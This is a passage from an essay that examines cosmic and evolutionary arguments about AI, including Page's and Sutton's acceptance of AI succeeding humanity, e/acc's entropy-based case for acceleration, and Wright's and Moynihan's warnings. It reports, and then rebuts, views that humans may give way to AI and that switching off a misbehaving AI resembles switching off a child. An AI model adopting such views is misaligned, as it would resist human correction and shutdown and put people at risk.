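In Tegmark's account, Page also argued that life would have to become digital to spread through the galaxy, and he accused Musk of being "specieist" for treating silicon-based life as inferior. Musk gave a similar account in 2026 when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, saying Page had told him that the end of humanity would be fine as long as AI survived, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk warns of ‘apocalyptic' AI risks in OpenAI trial*. Musk opposes Page's views, so his account of them needs some caution.

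If a machine could suffer, it would be arbitrary to ignore its suffering because it was made of silicon, so the charge of speciesism contains a serious point. That is a reason to care about machines as well as people, but it doesn't justify letting machines replace people. Winning a competition doesn't make the winner better either. Rats that reach an island often wipe out its ground-nesting birds, and conservationists don't consider that an improvement.

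Sutton places AI in a sequence much like Christian's. He told Patel that the universe has four great stages: dust, stars, life and designed entities. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. For example, we can have children without knowing how intelligence arises. He says people will understand the intelligence that they design, so they will be able to change it in new ways and at new speeds. That doesn't describe current AI very well, since, as Smart notes, developers now train AI systems instead of coding them, and nobody understands the resulting algorithms.

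Sutton welcomes the change for several reasons. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building one would be a great success. He thinks that humanity's record is fairly bad, and that people who try to impose their plan on the whole future will end up fighting those with a different one. He also says that people can choose to see AI as their offspring or as strangers. He compares switching off a misbehaving AI to switching off a child, as Landymore reports, and says it would be acceptable for humans to give way if they were holding the universe back.

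Patel answered that calling AI our offspring doesn't settle whether we should trust it, since the Nazis were human too. He said an unhappy Russian in the 1900s would have been wise to ask what kind of change the revolutionaries wanted. He suggested that people should at least give AI robust values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether any values were universal. Patel thought not, but said this doesn't stop anyone from raising a child well.

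Sutton then conceded that change should be voluntary. Most people have not agreed to a succession, so by his own standard a small group of developers has no right to bring one about.

In the summary of a lecture, *The future of AI*, Sutton describes AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", and concludes that people should embrace it with courage and pride. This conclusion also requires the premise that the next step is worth having, since people don't feel obliged to embrace every big step, such as the burning out of the Sun.

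### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible. One of its founders, writing under a pseudonym, sets out its physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (beff). He starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter driven by a flow of energy can organise itself. He claims that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. He thinks life, intelligence and capitalism all do this, so he wants people to follow the "will of the universe" and help them grow.

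The physics doesn't support such a strong claim. The theorem behind it, which Gavin Crooks published in 1999, compares a process with its exact reverse:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

where ΔS is the entropy that the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. If ΔS is 10k, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. But the formula doesn't compare one forward process with another. Burning a book produces far more entropy than leaving it on a shelf to turn yellow, yet most books stay on their shelves because nothing sets fire to them.

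Entropy would also be a strange thing to pursue. If the Sun became a black hole, everyone would freeze, yet the Sun's entropy would be about ten billion billion times as high as it is now, a bigger increase than any civilisation on Earth could achieve.

The movement has better arguments that don't need thermodynamics. Beff says that regulators can't observe or predict a complicated economy well enough to control it, and that a society that allows many experiments will adapt faster than one that allows few. He cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that links the speed of natural selection to the amount of variation in fitness. These are good reasons to let people try new products when the harm from failure is limited. But fitness in Fisher's theorem means reproductive success, which a virus can also have. The case for experiments also weakens when one failed experiment could harm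 everybody.

A reader of the notes objected with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer. He says the universe wants her body's nutrients to return to the soil, and he spends the whole visit lecturing her on the nitrogen cycle. What he says about nitrogen may be correct, but it gives him no reason to let her die.

A supporter could reply that cancer kills its host, whereas e/acc wants civilisation to grow. Growth is a better goal than entropy, but it is a human preference, and the supporter would have to defend it without appealing to the will of the universe. Beff also compares preferring the human form to the old belief that the Earth was at the centre of the universe. But wanting one's children to live isn't a claim about astronomy, so it can't be a factual mistake of that kind. As Landymore notes, people who call humans an expendable stepping stone still give intelligent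 beings a special role in the cosmos.

What a successor would be like also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* describes an AI that turns everything into paper clips. It makes no art, has no interest in philosophy and does science only to make more paper clips. The essay raises the question, for Page and the accelerationists, of whether a successor would be conscious. Beff's answer assumes that unconscious intelligence would lose out in competition. But bacteria have flourished for billions of years, apparently without much consciousness, so competition is a poor guarantee of consciousness.

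Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer quoted by Landymore, says that only a small number of people in AI want humanity to step aside, but that they hold very influential positions.

### A direction that leads to danger

Other writers see a direction in history and find it alarming. The journalist Robert Wright argued in *Nonzero* (2000) that human history is largely about situations in which one side can win without the other losing. His book on AI, *The God Test*, came out in June 2026. In an interview that month, *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he called the present "climactic" in the history of evolution because people are creating a form of intelligence that isn't based on carbon.

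Wright thinks the result depends on what people do. He says they are moving too fast and too recklessly and need to act together as a global community. His older theory supports this view, since sides with overlapping interests can both lose as well as both gain. He especially criticizes the idea that the United States must win an AI race against China, which he calls a "suicidal ideology". The usual reply is that if one country slows down, a less careful rival will take the lead. Wright believes racing destroys the cooperation that would solve this problem. He offers little detail on how to achieve that cooperation, though he takes some hope from renewed talks between the two countries and from an American decision to review powerful AI models.

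Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also expects society to become more complex. In RNZ's *Thomas Moynihan* (2025), he says that people seek knowledge partly to reduce risks, but knowledge also creates new ones. The same inquiry that improved farming also produced the hydrogen bomb. He describes the future as branching paths, some of which lead to destruction within decades. He won't say how likely that is, but mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for this century.

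Moynihan also thinks that the parts of a system lose some independence when they join into a more complex whole, as happened when single cells formed bodies and solitary hunters formed large groups. If AI helps to join humanity into something like a global brain, individuals will have to give up some independence too. He still hopes for a good outcome and points out that votes for women once seemed impossible. But people had to campaign for those votes, which did not come from greater complexity alone.

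### What a decision-maker could use

A company deciding whether to release an AI model needs to know how likely the model is to cause harm and how bad the harm could be. Christian's thresholds, Chaisson's measurements and Smart's theory don't help to estimate either, because they place a safe model and a dangerous one at the same point in the cosmic sequence. Tests of the model itself are much more useful, especially if the company decides beforehand which results would stop the release.

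Smart gives some practical advice that works whether or not the universe develops. He recommends asking at least two competing AI systems and some trusted people about any important decision, and pausing if the systems disagree. If each system is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If they share half their errors because they learned from similar data, both will be wrong at least 5% of the time. A hospital or bank that follows this rule should therefore choose systems that are as different as possible and check how often they make the same mistakes.

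The cosmic timescale is also a reason for patience, as Bostrom pointed out in a 2003 paper on the value of the far future. If civilisation could last a billion years, raising its chance of doing so by one percentage point would add 10 million years on average, while a ten-year delay would lose only ten. Sutton and Page should find this argument attractive, since they care about what intelligence will achieve over billions of years.

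Delay harms people alive today, including patients who might die waiting for a treatment that AI could have helped to discover. It also achieves little if developers don't use the time to make AI safer, or if others keep going. A government considering a pause would have to estimate these effects, and the schemes' account of the past 13.8 billion years wouldn't make that easier.
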